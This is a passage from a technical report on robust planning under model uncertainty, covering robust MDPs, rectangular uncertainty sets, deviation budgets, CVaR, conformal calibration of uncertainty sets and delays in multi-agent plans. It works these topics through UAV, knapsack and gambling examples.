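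Ignoring flat tyres in Tireworld fails at the first step, because a flat without a spare is a dead end that a different route makes less likely. Ignoring dropped blocks in Blocksworld passes the first step, because the agent can pick them up again. The second step is to check whether the simple plan uses many more actions than necessary. Extra actions may be acceptable for a robot with time to spare but not for one running on a battery.

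## How does planning against a set of possible models work?

A simplified model has to be tested against a better one, but a planner often has only a range of plausible values for each uncertain parameter. It can then group all the models that fit those ranges into an uncertainty set and look for a robust plan, one that performs acceptably whichever model is true.

### Choosing for the worst case

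Suppose a UAV can take one of two actions. Action A succeeds with probability 0.9 under the nominal model, but the uncertainty set allows anything from 0.5 to 0.95. Action B succeeds with probability 0.8 under every model in the set. A nominal planner chooses A. A robust planner compares the worst cases, 0.5 and 0.8, and chooses B. Choosing B lowers the success probability by 0.1 under the nominal model and raises it by 0.3 in the worst case.

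A robust MDP extends this rule to whole policies. It has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but a set 𝒫 of transition models instead of a single one. If V(π, P) is the value of policy π when P is the true model, the planner looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P) ]

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game. The planner chooses a policy, and then an opponent chooses the model in 𝒫 that gives the policy its lowest value. In the usual version the opponent knows the policy, including any probabilities with which it picks actions at random, but not which action will come up. The opponent is only a device for finding the worst case, since real wind doesn't respond to a UAV's plans. (Several agents that each plan in this way play a robust game with one another as well.)

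### The robust Bellman equation

The Bellman equation is the formula with which dynamic programming calculates each state's value. If the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, the equation needs only one change. The robust value of a state s satisfies

V(s) = max_a min_P Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The bracket contains the reward for moving to s′ plus the discounted robust value of s′. The sum averages this over the next states, weighted by the probabilities P. For each state and action, the opponent chooses the distribution in the set that minimizes this average. The planner then chooses the action with the largest minimum. If the set allows only one distribution, the minimum has no effect and this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

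For example, suppose a UAV that crosses a ridge ends up on course with probability 0.90, off course with probability 0.08 and wrecked with probability 0.02. These states are worth 100, 60 and 0 points, so crossing is worth 94.8 points on average. If the set includes every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.05, the worst one lowers the probability of staying on course to 0.85 and raises the probability of a wreck to 0.07, which reduces the average to 89.8. If a detour is certain to be worth 92 points, a nominal planner will still cross the ridge, but a robust planner will take the detour.

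Robust value iteration starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, just as in an ordinary MDP. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the largest error to less than a tenth of its starting size.

### Rectangularity

A set is (s,a)-rectangular if the opponent can choose the next-state distribution for each state and action independently of all the others. It is s-rectangular if the choices for different states are independent, but the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. The name comes from the rectangle, which contains every combination of its horizontal and vertical coordinates.

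Rectangularity makes the problem solvable because it turns the opponent's task into an MDP too. Once the planner has fixed a policy, the opponent chooses a distribution in each state to minimize the total reward. Its choice in one state never restricts its choices in others, so it can choose the worst distribution in every state, and dynamic programming finds the resulting minimum.

The two kinds of rectangularity can give very different worst cases. Suppose a UAV must fly through a left or a right passage. The left one succeeds with probability 0.9 in a west wind and 0.3 in an east wind, and the right one does the reverse. An (s,a)-rectangular set allows the opponent to choose a different wind for each passage, so each has a worst-case success probability of 0.3. In an s-rectangular set, the opponent must pick one wind for both, so a UAV that chooses a passage by tossing a coin succeeds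 with probability (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 in either wind.

An (s,a)-rectangular set always has a deterministic best policy, but as the example shows, the best policy for an s-rectangular set may be random. Grand-Clément points out that a random policy can be hard to justify to the people who must apply it, for instance in medicine. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, argue that s-rectangular sets typically give better policies because they restrict the opponent more. Their algorithms solve several common types of s-rectangular problem orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

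Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this using a problem in which the planner has no choices. A UAV moves among n sites and earns 1 point whenever it is at its base. The opponent sets the transition probabilities along a given list of routes, but the probabilities of arriving at each site must add up to 1. This rule links the states, because if the probability of moving from one site to another is 1, the probability of moving there from any other site must be 0.

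The opponent wants to keep the UAV away from the base for as long as possible. Under the rule, the average time between visits is at most n steps. The UAV's value is therefore at least 1/(1−γⁿ), and it equals this bound only if the routes allow a tour that visits every site exactly once before returning. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so computing the worst case is NP-hard too.

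### Why rectangular sets are over-cautious

A rectangular set allows every estimate to be at its worst at the same time, because the choices are independent. Suppose a route crosses 20 areas, each with an estimated crash risk of 2% and a true risk somewhere between 0% and 4%. Under the nominal model, the UAV survives the route with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. In the worst case in the rectangular set, that probability is 0.96²⁰, or 44%.

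This would happen only if all 20 estimates were too low by the full two percentage points. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over the range, the chance that all 20 risks exceed even 3% is about one in a trillion. The average risk exceeds 2.5% only about 3% of the time, and at an average of 2.5% the UAV still has about a 60% chance of surviving. A robust planner would still reject this route in favor of one with a known 50% chance of survival.

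The worst case is more realistic if the errors have a common cause. When all 20 estimates come from one wind forecast, they may well all be too low. But a common cause can also rule out combinations that a rectangular set includes. Suppose a UAV flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction, at an airspeed five times the wind speed. Each leg takes 40 units of fuel in calm air, 50 against the wind and 33 with it. A wind along the route is a headwind on one leg and a tailwind on the other, so the trip takes 83 units. A rectangular set allows a headwind both ways, so the planner reserves 100.

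### Less cautious sets

One remedy is to limit how often the opponent may depart from the nominal model. Grand-Clément describes a version known as "lightning does not strike twice", in which the opponent may deviate at most k times during a mission. In the 20-area example, setting k = 3 raises the worst-case survival probability from 44% to 0.96³ × 0.98¹⁷ = 63%.

The planner can still use dynamic programming if it adds the number of remaining deviations to the state. Let W_k(s) be the robust value of state s with k deviations left. Then

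W_k(s) = max_a min{ Ê[r + γW_k(s′)], min_P E_P[r + γW_{k−1}(s′)] }

Ê is the average under the nominal model, and E_P is the average under another distribution in the set. In each step, the opponent either follows the nominal model and keeps its k deviations, or uses one deviation to choose a worse distribution. When k = 0, only the nominal average remains. The number of states grows by a factor of only k + 1.

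The weakness of this method is that the planner has to know how many deviations have already happened. Grand-Clément notes that the planner usually can't tell from a single transition which distribution produced it. If a UAV drifts off course once, the cause could be bad luck under the nominal model or a higher risk of drifting.

A second remedy is to use a set of models that links states, as the single unknown wind links the two legs of the UAV's trip. Such a set describes the uncertainty more accurately, but planning against it is NP-hard in general, and the best policy may need memory. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. In one possible model only the first action leads to a reward, and in the other only the second does. Without memory, the agent's best policy is to choose each action with equal probability every time, which earns half the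 maximum. If the agent remembers its first action and whether it was rewarded, it can identify the true model and earn every later reward.

Memory gives no such advantage when a rectangular set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its models. In the example, one mixture gives each action a 50% chance of a reward every time, so the agent learns nothing from the first result. A planner that uses a convex rectangular set therefore assigns no worst-case benefit to finding out which model is true, even when a short test would identify it.

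Factor models link states while keeping the problem solvable. They treat every transition distribution as a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors, so an error in one factor affects many states. But Grand-Clément proves that if rewards don't depend on the next state, any fixed policy has the same worst case under a factor set as under the rectangular set made from it. This is because the worst version of a factor is the one that leads to the least valuable states, wherever the agent is, so the link doesn't stop the opponent from doing its worst in every state. If rewards do depend on the next state, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with one factor.

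Factor models may still make the planner less cautious if it can estimate a few factors more precisely than hundreds of separate distributions, because the set of possible models can then be smaller. Ho and colleagues cite a proof that the two rectangular forms are essentially the only ones that allow dynamic programming for every choice of rewards.

Distributional robustness accounts for how likely the models are. The planner considers a set of probability distributions over models and maximises the average value under the worst distribution. In the opening example, suppose the planner is at least 90% sure that action A succeeds with probability 0.85 or more. The worst distribution consistent with this belief gives a 90% chance to 0.85 and 10% to 0.5. A's average success probability is then 0.815, so the planner now prefers A to B.

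Grand-Clément shows that this approach often reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. If the transition probabilities are drawn afresh at each step, independently for each state, only their averages affect a policy's value. The planner can then replace each distribution over models with its average model and solve the robust MDP for the resulting set, provided that set is compact and convex. The approach helps only because the set of averages can be smaller than the set of all possible models.

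The reduction fails if one model is drawn at random at the start and holds for the whole mission, as in the earlier example of a gap that is either always clear or always blocked. Planning is then intractable in general, even with only two candidate models whose probabilities the planner knows.

### Choosing among equally robust policies

Worst-case value sometimes doesn't distinguish between policies. For example, if the models differ in wind strength and no policy can succeed in the strongest wind, every policy has the same worst-case value, and a robust planner may return a poor policy. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second requirement.

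One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. Abate and colleagues look for policies that are both optimal in the worst case and best-effort. A best-effort policy isn't necessarily optimal in the worst case. In the opening example, action A is best-effort because it beats B whenever its true success probability is above 0.8, but its worst case is lower than B's.

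Their illustration has two states. The agent starts in the first, where it earns nothing, and earns 1 point for each step in the second. From the second state, it returns to the first with probability 0.5. One action moves the agent from the first state to the second with probability ξ, and the other does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ ranges from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0, the agent never leaves the first state, and every policy earns nothing. All policies are therefore equally robust, but the second action is better for every other value of ξ. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.25, always taking the first action is worth 2.9 points and always taking the second is worth 4.5.

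Abate and colleagues prove that a policy with both properties always exists for s-rectangular sets, and their algorithm for finding one adds little computation to robust value iteration. But the method only breaks ties between policies with the same worst-case value, so it will choose a policy worth 50 points in the worst case and 51 otherwise over one worth 49 in the worst case and 90 otherwise. Several best-effort policies can also remain, each better than the others under some models, and the definition provides no basis for choosing among them.

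### Robust tree search

When there are too many states for value iteration, a planner can use Monte Carlo tree search. This method simulates many runs from the current state, builds a tree of the states they reach, and runs more simulations of the actions that look promising. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that plans for the worst case. The ordinary method averages the values of the simulated next states, while this version computes the average under each distribution in a set close to the observed frequencies and uses the lowest.

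Dam and colleagues prove that after n simulated runs, the error in the starting state's average estimated value is at most proportional to 1/√n, the same rate as for the ordinary method. The proof does not show how the error depends on the number of states and actions or the depth of the tree. The extra computation per update is small. With S possible next states, finding the worst distribution takes at most on the order of S log S operations, compared with S for an ordinary average.

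They tested the method on the gambler's problem, in which a gambler bets until reaching a target sum or going broke. They planned with win probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then ran the plans at other probabilities. The robust versions had steadier success rates than the ordinary one. According to Dam and colleagues, an ordinary planner that assumes a win probability of at least 0.5 makes a single large bet, which fails badly if the true probability is lower. The robust planners make smaller bets, which preserve the gambler's capital.

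This explanation conflicts with a classical 1965 result by Dubins and Savage. If each bet pays even money and the gambler wins less than half of them, the best strategy is bold play, which means staking everything or just enough to reach the target. Many small bets make the long-run average more certain, which helps only if that average is a gain. The table shows the chance of turning 5 units into 10.

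| Probability of winning each bet | One bet of 5 units | Repeated bets of 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 99.9% |

A planner that trusts a win probability of 0.6 should therefore make small bets, but these do badly if the true probability is 0.4. A robust planner should make large bets. Dam and colleagues used a robustness budget of 0.5. Measured as total variation distance, this allows the win probability to fall from 0.6 to 0.1. At 0.1, a single bet of 5 units succeeds 10% of the time, while repeated bets of 1 unit succeed 0.002% of the time.

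Discounting doesn't resolve the conflict. The experiments used γ = 0.99, which favours quick wins, but with a win probability of 0.6, the discounted value of reaching the target is still higher for the small bets (0.74) than for the single bet (0.59). The ordinary planner's large bets therefore probably came from inaccurate search rather than from trusting the model too much. The steadier success rates may be real, but smaller bets cannot explain an advantage in an unfavourable game.

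A second test, Frozen Lake, raises a similar doubt. An agent crosses a grid with hazards, and each move may fail. The table gives success rates for plans made with an assumed failure probability of 0.3. The robust versions differ in how they measure the distance between distributions. Chi-squared distance uses squared relative changes in probability, and Wasserstein distance also counts how far probability moves between states.

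| Planner | True failure probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Robust, total variation | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Robust, chi-squared | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Robust, Wasserstein | 58% | 32% | 20% |

Two of the robust planners did far better than the ordinary one even when the assumed probability was correct. Dam and colleagues suggest that cautious plans are more reliable in general. But the ordinary planner maximises the discounted score for the assumed probability, so it would have had the highest discounted score here if the planners had all found their best plans. Success rates can differ from discounted scores, but probably not enough to explain a threefold difference. The ordinary search apparently found poor plans, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from protection against model error.

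### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee of a robust plan holds only if the true system is in the uncertainty set. In that case, every policy's realised value is at least as high as its worst-case value. The optimizer's curse does not affect this guarantee, because the lower bounds hold for all policies at once, including the one with the highest bound. Grand-Clément states that if an uncertainty set built from random data has a 95% chance of containing the true system, the plan has at least a 95% chance of achieving at least its worst-case value.

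A set of models is less likely to include the true system when it depends on many uncertain numbers. If a planner builds its set from 100 independent estimates and gives each a 95% confidence interval, all 100 intervals are correct only 0.6% of the time. For a 95% chance that they are all correct, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.95%. The plan may still do at least as well as its predicted worst case when some intervals are wrong, because the other numbers are rarely all at their worst, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. How wide to make the intervals depends on how much performance is lost by widening them.

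A larger set of models doesn't help if it still leaves out the error that matters. In the opening example, the planner chose action B because it succeeds with probability 0.8 under every model in the set. If an unmodelled fault reduces the true probability to 0.4, action B is worse than action A's worst case.

Some types of set give no protection against certain structural errors in the nominal model. A common type contains all distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nominal one is below some limit. This divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives probability to a state the nominal model rules out. In the windy grid from the start of the report, the nominal model has no wind and each move has only one possible result, so the set contains only that model, however high the limit. The robust plan is then the nominal plan, which reached the goal in 29% of runs.

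A set defined by total variation distance can include the wind, but it needs a budget of 0.225 to cover the true system in a cell with four free neighbours. If one of those neighbours is a danger zone, the opponent can assign the full 22.5% probability to it, although the real wind sends the UAV there only 7.5% of the time.

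## What does robustness cost, and how much of it should a planner buy?

A larger uncertainty set is more likely to contain the true system, but a plan that guards against every system in the set usually scores lower if the nominal model is right. This loss in nominal score is called the price of robustness. The planner has to choose a point on the curve of nominal score against amount of protection.

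### Why the first units of protection are cheap

Suppose the fuel a mission needs differs from the prediction by a normally distributed error. Each standard deviation of reserve fuel lowers the score by 10 points because the UAV visits fewer targets, and running out of fuel lowers it by 1,000.

| Reserve (standard deviations) | Chance of running out | Average loss avoided by the last unit | Cost of the last unit |
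|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | |
| 1 | 15.9% | 341 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 136 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 21 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.3 | 10 |

Each of the first three units of reserve fuel saves more points than it loses, but the fourth does not. The best reserve is about 2.7 standard deviations, where adding a little more fuel would lose as many points as it saves. If the penalty for running out were 10,000 points instead, the best reserve would rise only to about 3.5 standard deviations.

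In this example every unit reduces performance by the same amount and only the benefit shrinks. In other problems each extra unit also reduces performance more than the one before, because small changes to the best plan make very little difference. If the score falls with the square of the distance from the nominal route, the first metre away from a danger zone lowers it by 1 point and the tenth lowers it by 19. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, found this pattern in worst-case planning with concave rewards, where each extra unit of a good thing adds less than the one before. A little robustness greatly reduced the variance of the reward on new data, while the effect on the average was almost an order of magnitude smaller.

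### A budget for deviations

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the planner decide how many uncertain quantities to guard against. For a constraint with n uncertain numbers, each within a known range around its nominal value, the planner chooses a budget Γ between 0 and n. The plan must satisfy the constraint even if any Γ of the numbers take their worst values while the rest stay nominal. Γ = 0 gives the nominal plan, and Γ = n guards against all the numbers taking their worst values at once. If the original problem is a linear program, the robust version is one too, so it remains easy to solve.

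For example, suppose a UAV flies 100 legs that each take 10 units of fuel, plus or minus at most 1. The UAV carries 1,000 units under the nominal plan, 1,100 under the fully protected plan, and 1,031 with Γ = 31.

More than 31 legs will probably differ from the prediction, but some will use less fuel than expected. If the errors are independent and symmetric, meaning that an error of a given size is equally likely in either direction, then

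chance of violating the constraint ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n)

With n = 100, the bound falls to 1% at Γ ≈ 30.3 and to 0.8% at Γ = 31. The planner needs only the range of each error, not its distribution.

The proof is short when all the ranges are equal, as they are here. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the errors, each between −1 and 1. The UAV runs out of fuel only if their sum exceeds Γ. For any positive number θ, the probability of this is at most the average of exp(θ(z₁ + … + zₙ)) divided by exp(θΓ). Because the errors are independent, that average is a product of n factors, and because they are symmetric, each factor is at most exp(θ²/2). The probability is therefore at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ), which is smallest when θ = Γ/n. Substituting this value gives the bound. The bound also holds for unequal ranges, because the budget then covers the Γ errors with the largest ranges.

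Since Γ grows only with the square root of n, protection takes a smaller share of the full reserve when there are many independent errors:

| Uncertain numbers (n) | Γ needed for a 1% bound | Share of full protection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 96% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 303 | 3.0% |

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method in 2004 on a knapsack problem, in which the planner chooses the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The problem had 200 items with nominal weights between 20 and 29, and the limit was 4,000. Each true weight could differ from its nominal value by up to 10%. With so many small items, the nominal plan can fill the knapsack almost exactly, so it should be overweight about half the time. For the robust plans, the table uses a tighter bound than the exponential one.

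| Γ | Value of the items | Value given up | Chance of excess weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | 0 | about 50% |
| 14.1 | 5,557 | 0.63% | at most 18% |
| 25.5 | 5,531 | 1.09% | at most 4.2% |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.54% | at most 0.57% |
| 59.4 | 5,456 | 2.43% | at most 0.002% |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | 0 |

Giving up the first 86 points reduces the chance of excess weight from about 50% to at most 0.57%. Full protection requires giving up another 223 points and lowers that chance by at most another 0.57 percentage points.

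### Four ways to choose among risky plans

The Γ budget limits the errors the planner considers. A planner can also compare each plan's possible scores directly. Suppose an operator has four plans whose scores depend on the weather.

| Plan | Calm (90%) | Windy (6%) | Storm (4%) | Average score | Chance of scoring below 50 | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 10 | 91.6 | 10% | 16 |
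| B | 95 | 60 | 0 | 89.1 | 4% | 36 |
| C | 85 | 70 | 40 | 82.3 | 4% | 58 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 50 | 59.0 | 0% | 50 |

Four common criteria lead to four different choices:

- Expected value is the average score, and plan A has the highest.
- Worst-case planning compares the lowest scores and selects plan D.
- A chance constraint requires a bad outcome to have at most a stated probability. If a score below 50 may occur at most 5% of the time, plan A is ruled out, and B has the highest average of the rest.
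- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. For the worst 10%, plan C is best.

The worst-case criterion doesn't depend on probabilities, so it would select plan D even if the chance of a storm were one in a million. The chance constraint limits how often bad outcomes occur but not how bad they are, so plan B would still be chosen if its storm score were −100, because its average would be 85.1. A chance constraint can also make the choice change abruptly. If storms had a probability of 5.1%, plans B and C would both violate the constraint, and the operator would have to accept plan D.

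CVaR depends on the probability and size of the losses, and on the share of outcomes, starting from the worst, that the planner averages. In this example, plan D is best for shares below 6%, C between 6% and 32%, B between 32% and 50%, and A above 50%. At 100%, CVaR equals expected value.

CVaR is often easier to optimise than a chance constraint. For a share α, it equals the largest value, over all numbers t, of

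t − E[max(t − score, 0)]/α

For plan C and α = 0.1, the best t is 70, which gives 70 − (0.04 × 30)/0.1 = 58. The planner can search for t and the plan together, which is a linear program if the scores and limits are linear and there are finitely many scenarios. The weakness is that the estimate depends on rare events, and the worst 5% of 200 recorded flights is only ten flights.

A planner can also maximise the average of a transformed score in which gains count for less as the score rises. In *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments*, a 1990s paper put online in 2013, Pimentel and Brem (2013) used V^(1−R), where V is the score rescaled to between 0 and 1. A higher "robustness factor" R makes the planner more cautious. They tested it on a robot arm that stacks blocks, where most types of action fail 28% of the time and valuable blocks earn more points when they are higher up.

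With R = 0.5, the plan could earn 51 points if all six actions succeeded, but only 13 if it failed after the first three. With R = 0.6, the best possible score was 43, but the arm needed only two successful actions to put the most valuable block in its final place. In 10,000 simulated runs, the R = 0.5 plan averaged 32.06 points with a standard deviation of 9.67, while the more cautious R = 0.6 plan averaged 31.50 with a standard deviation of 6.82. The cautious plan's average was therefore 1.7% lower, and its standard deviation was 29% smaller.

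### Counting the models in which a plan works

When a plan either reaches its goal or fails, the planner can measure robustness as the share of possible models in which the plan succeeds. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, developed this measure for models whose author knows where information is missing. The author marks conditions that an action might need and effects it might have, and can attach a probability to each. K marks give 2ᴷ possible models, and a plan's robustness is the total probability of those in which it succeeds.

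In their example, a plan has two actions and three yes-or-no unknowns, which give eight possible models. The first action achieves the goal unless it needs a condition that is missing. The second might achieve the goal by itself, and it might have a side effect that makes no difference here. The plan succeeds in six of the eight models, so its robustness is 75% if they are equally likely. If there is a 90% chance that the first action needs the missing condition, robustness falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. A worst-case planner would score the plan zero in either case, since it fails in at least one model.

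Their 2011 experiments show that extra robustness can require longer plans. In a delivery problem, robots had to load heavy containers onto trucks, and each manufacturer's robots had a 70% chance of being unable to lift them. All robots from one manufacturer shared the same fault, so trying again with the same type didn't help. With robots from k manufacturers, the chance of success was 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The table shows this chance alongside the lengths of the plans that Nguyen and colleagues found when a plan had to use all k types.

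| Manufacturers used | Robustness | Actions in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32 |
| 2 | 51% | 42 |
| 3 | 66% | 50 |
| 4 | 76% | 58 |
| 5 | 83% | 66 |

The second manufacturer adds 21 percentage points for ten actions, while the fifth adds 7 points for eight. The planner did not always return plans on this curve, because it ignored action costs. With five manufacturers available and a required robustness of 40%, it returned a 66-action plan, although the 42-action plan would have been enough. The curve can also have large steps. In a satellite imaging problem, the plan grew from 10 actions to 37 when the required robustness rose from 30% to 40%, because a second instrument had to be prepared.

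The number of possible models doubles with every unknown, so counting them exactly becomes impractical. A planner can instead test a plan in randomly drawn models, and 400 draws usually estimate the share of models in which it succeeds to within 5 percentage points. *Quantifying Plans Robustness* (Castellanos-Paez, 2025) proposes a statistical framework for measuring robustness in noisy environments, but leaves using the measure to guide the search for plans to future work.

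### When replanning is possible

A failed assumption is less serious if the agent can replan. In *Reasoning About Plan Robustness Versus Plan Cost for Partially Informed Agents* (2020), Keren, Bernardini and colleagues therefore count the possible starting states from which a plan will reach the goal without replanning. In one example, an agent crosses a grid where six cells may each be free or blocked, which gives 64 possible states. The shortest plan takes 4 moves but assumes that three of those cells are free, so it works in only 8 states. A detour takes 10 moves and works in all 64.

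The method adds a penalty C for each assumption. The short plan's total is then 4 + 3C and the detour's is 10, so between these two the planner switches to the detour when C exceeds 2. A very small penalty gives the most robust of the shortest plans, and a very large one gives the shortest of the most robust plans.

The right penalty depends on how much harm a failed assumption does. If all 64 states are equally likely, the short plan works one time in eight. It beats the detour on average only if the agent needs fewer than 10.9 moves in total when the plan fails. That limit is less than one move more than the agent would need if it took the detour from the start.

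In 2020, Keren and colleagues counted the total number of actions agents took, including those after replanning. In Colour-Balls, where an agent delivers balls whose colours it does not know in advance, the most robust plans led to the fewest actions because they needed less replanning. In Wumpus, where an agent must avoid pits and monsters in a grid, following the most robust of the shortest plans led to the fewest actions. Plans with no assumptions failed to solve most instances in both tests. The number of actions in a plan was therefore a poor guide to the number the agent took.

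In Colour-Balls, telling the agent more at the start sometimes increased the total cost. Keren and colleagues suggest that the extra information can lead the agent to a plan that fails.

### Choosing the level from data

A planner with records of past predictions can use conformal prediction to set the size of an uncertainty set. Suppose an operator has the errors in predicted fuel use from 99 flights and wants a set that covers the next flight 95% of the time. The operator uses the 95th smallest error as the limit. If the next flight is exchangeable with the others, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it lies within the limit is at least 95%, whatever the distribution of errors. With fewer than 19 past flights, no finite limit gives this guarantee.

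The guarantee is an average over all flights. If one flight in six is in strong wind, the set could cover 99% of the calm flights and only 75% of the windy ones. The guarantee can also fail when conditions change, for example if all the records come from summer and the next flight is in winter.

In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) write that an uncertainty set that is too small may exclude the true outcome and result in a catastrophic decision. A set that is too large can lead a power company to build unnecessary equipment or a shop to keep too much stock.

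A plan can succeed even when the true outcome lies outside the uncertainty set, so the usual target of 95% coverage is often the wrong one. In the 100-leg flight, the budget limits the set to errors whose absolute values add up to at most 31 units. If each error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, that total is about 50, so the true outcome is almost never in the set. Even so, the UAV's chance of running out of fuel is well under 1%, because positive and negative errors cancel.

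Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, let the planner see the trade-off before choosing. For each size of set, they calculate the robust decision for past cases and record two things. Miscoverage is the share of outcomes outside the set, and regret is how much worse the decision was than the best one in hindsight. They then raise each average to allow for the unseen next case:

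estimate = (n × average + B)/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of past cases and B is the largest possible regret. With 50 cases, an average regret of 10 and a largest possible regret of 200, the estimate is 13.7. If the size is fixed in advance, the estimate is on average at least as high as the true expected regret.

In tests on linear programming, stock ordering, investment and shortest-path problems, three standard ways of aiming for 95% coverage gave low miscoverage but high regret. Given a stated preference between low miscoverage and low regret, the new method chose set sizes close to the best compromise. An operator who cares mostly about coverage might still prefer the 95% sets. In the stock-ordering and investment problems, some set sizes were worse than others on both measures, so a planner could avoid them without a trade-off.

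Choosing a size after looking at these estimates brings back the optimizer's curse, so Zhou and Zhu choose the size with one half of the data and calculate the final estimates with the other half.

The shape of an uncertainty set matters as well as its size. A UAV with little fuel but plenty of time needs protection against high fuel use, and guarding against small delays too may reduce performance needlessly. Chen and colleagues adjust the sides of the set to reduce the worst-case loss of the resulting decision, then recalibrate its size on new data. They warn that using the same data for both steps makes the set too small. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) instead selects a few directions of uncertainty to keep, then uses separate data to choose the set's size so that the robust solution reaches a target level of coverage.

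### Correlated errors

The Γ budget's small reserve is adequate only if errors are independent. Suppose one wrong wind forecast changes the fuel used on all 100 legs by the same amount, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The 31-unit reserve is then too small whenever the error exceeds 0.31 per leg, which happens 34.5% of the time. The formula's upper bound was 0.8%.

A planner that knows about the common cause can apply the budget to causes instead of legs. With four independent forecasts that each cover 25 legs, n is 4 instead of 100. Even the largest budget, Γ = 4, then gives a bound of 13.5%, so the formula can't show that the risk is below 1%. If each forecast's error is equally likely to be −1 or 1, all four errors take their worst value together 6.25% of the time, and any reserve below 100 units is then too small. A planner that knows only the errors' ranges therefore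 needs all 100 units, which cover the worst case, to be sure the risk is below 1%. More detailed knowledge of the forecast errors could justify a smaller reserve.

Past data shows correlations between errors only if the records preserve them. If an operator calibrates the error of each leg separately, the range for every leg can be correct while the total for the flight is badly wrong. Calibrating the fuel used by whole flights avoids this problem because the totals include shared errors. But a set based on 99 flights that all had good forecasts contains no evidence about bad forecasts.

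### Are robust plans too timid?

Critics often object that robust plans are too cautious to be useful, and they are often right about plans that guard against every error at once. In the knapsack problem, full protection gives up 173 points compared with Γ = 59.4 to remove a risk of at most 0.002%. This is worthwhile on average only if the penalty for excess weight is more than about 9.5 million points. At such low probabilities, the planner should worry more about whether the errors are independent.

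The usual reply is that this objection relies on measuring the loss in the wrong model. A robust plan can't do better than the nominal plan in the nominal model, because the nominal plan is by definition the best one there. In the windy grid described earlier, the short route looked better in the windless model, although the longer one was far more likely to reach the goal.

Even so, a cautious plan can do worse than an ordinary one in the true system. The cautious UAV planner described earlier had far fewer failures than the ordinary one but a lower average score, even after penalties. Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how likely the errors are and how much harm a failure does. For the knapsack, the plan with Γ = 36.8 gives up 86 points and reduces the chance of excess weight by about 49 percentage points. It is better on average if the loss from excess weight is more than about 174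 points, or 3% of the value of the items. If the only consequence is a fee smaller than that, the nominal plan is better.

The worst-case score is also a poor general measure, because it describes a model that may be very unlikely. A fairer comparison tests both plans on data that the planner did not use to choose them, or in several plausible models, and includes the full consequences of failures. If the robust plan still performs worse, it has too much protection or the wrong kind.

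## What changes when several agents share one plan?

When several agents share a plan, each depends on what the others do, so an error that has little effect on one agent can delay or stop the whole team. A model can also predict each agent's behavior accurately and still mispredict how the team behaves together.

### Waiting for the last agent

Suppose a joint task can start only when every UAV has arrived, and each arrival time is normally distributed with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 2 minutes. A model that replaces random times with their averages predicts a start at 10 minutes, which is usually too early because the task must wait for the last UAV. The table assumes that the arrival times are independent.

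| UAVs | Average start (minutes) | Chance of starting by minute 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 84% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 71% |
| 5 | 12.3 | 42% |
| 10 | 13.1 | 18% |

The mathematics is the same as for the optimizer's curse, except that the latest arrival replaces the highest estimate. The error would not show up in flight records for single UAVs, because the model predicts each UAV's flight correctly.

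Early arrivals don't make up for late ones, so the delays accumulate. If ten UAVs carry out five joint tasks in a row, with a trip like this before each, they spend 65 minutes travelling and waiting instead of the predicted 50. Shared causes of delay shorten the wait. If the same wind affects all ten UAVs and their arrival times have a correlation of 0.5, each task starts after an average of 12.2 minutes instead of about 13.

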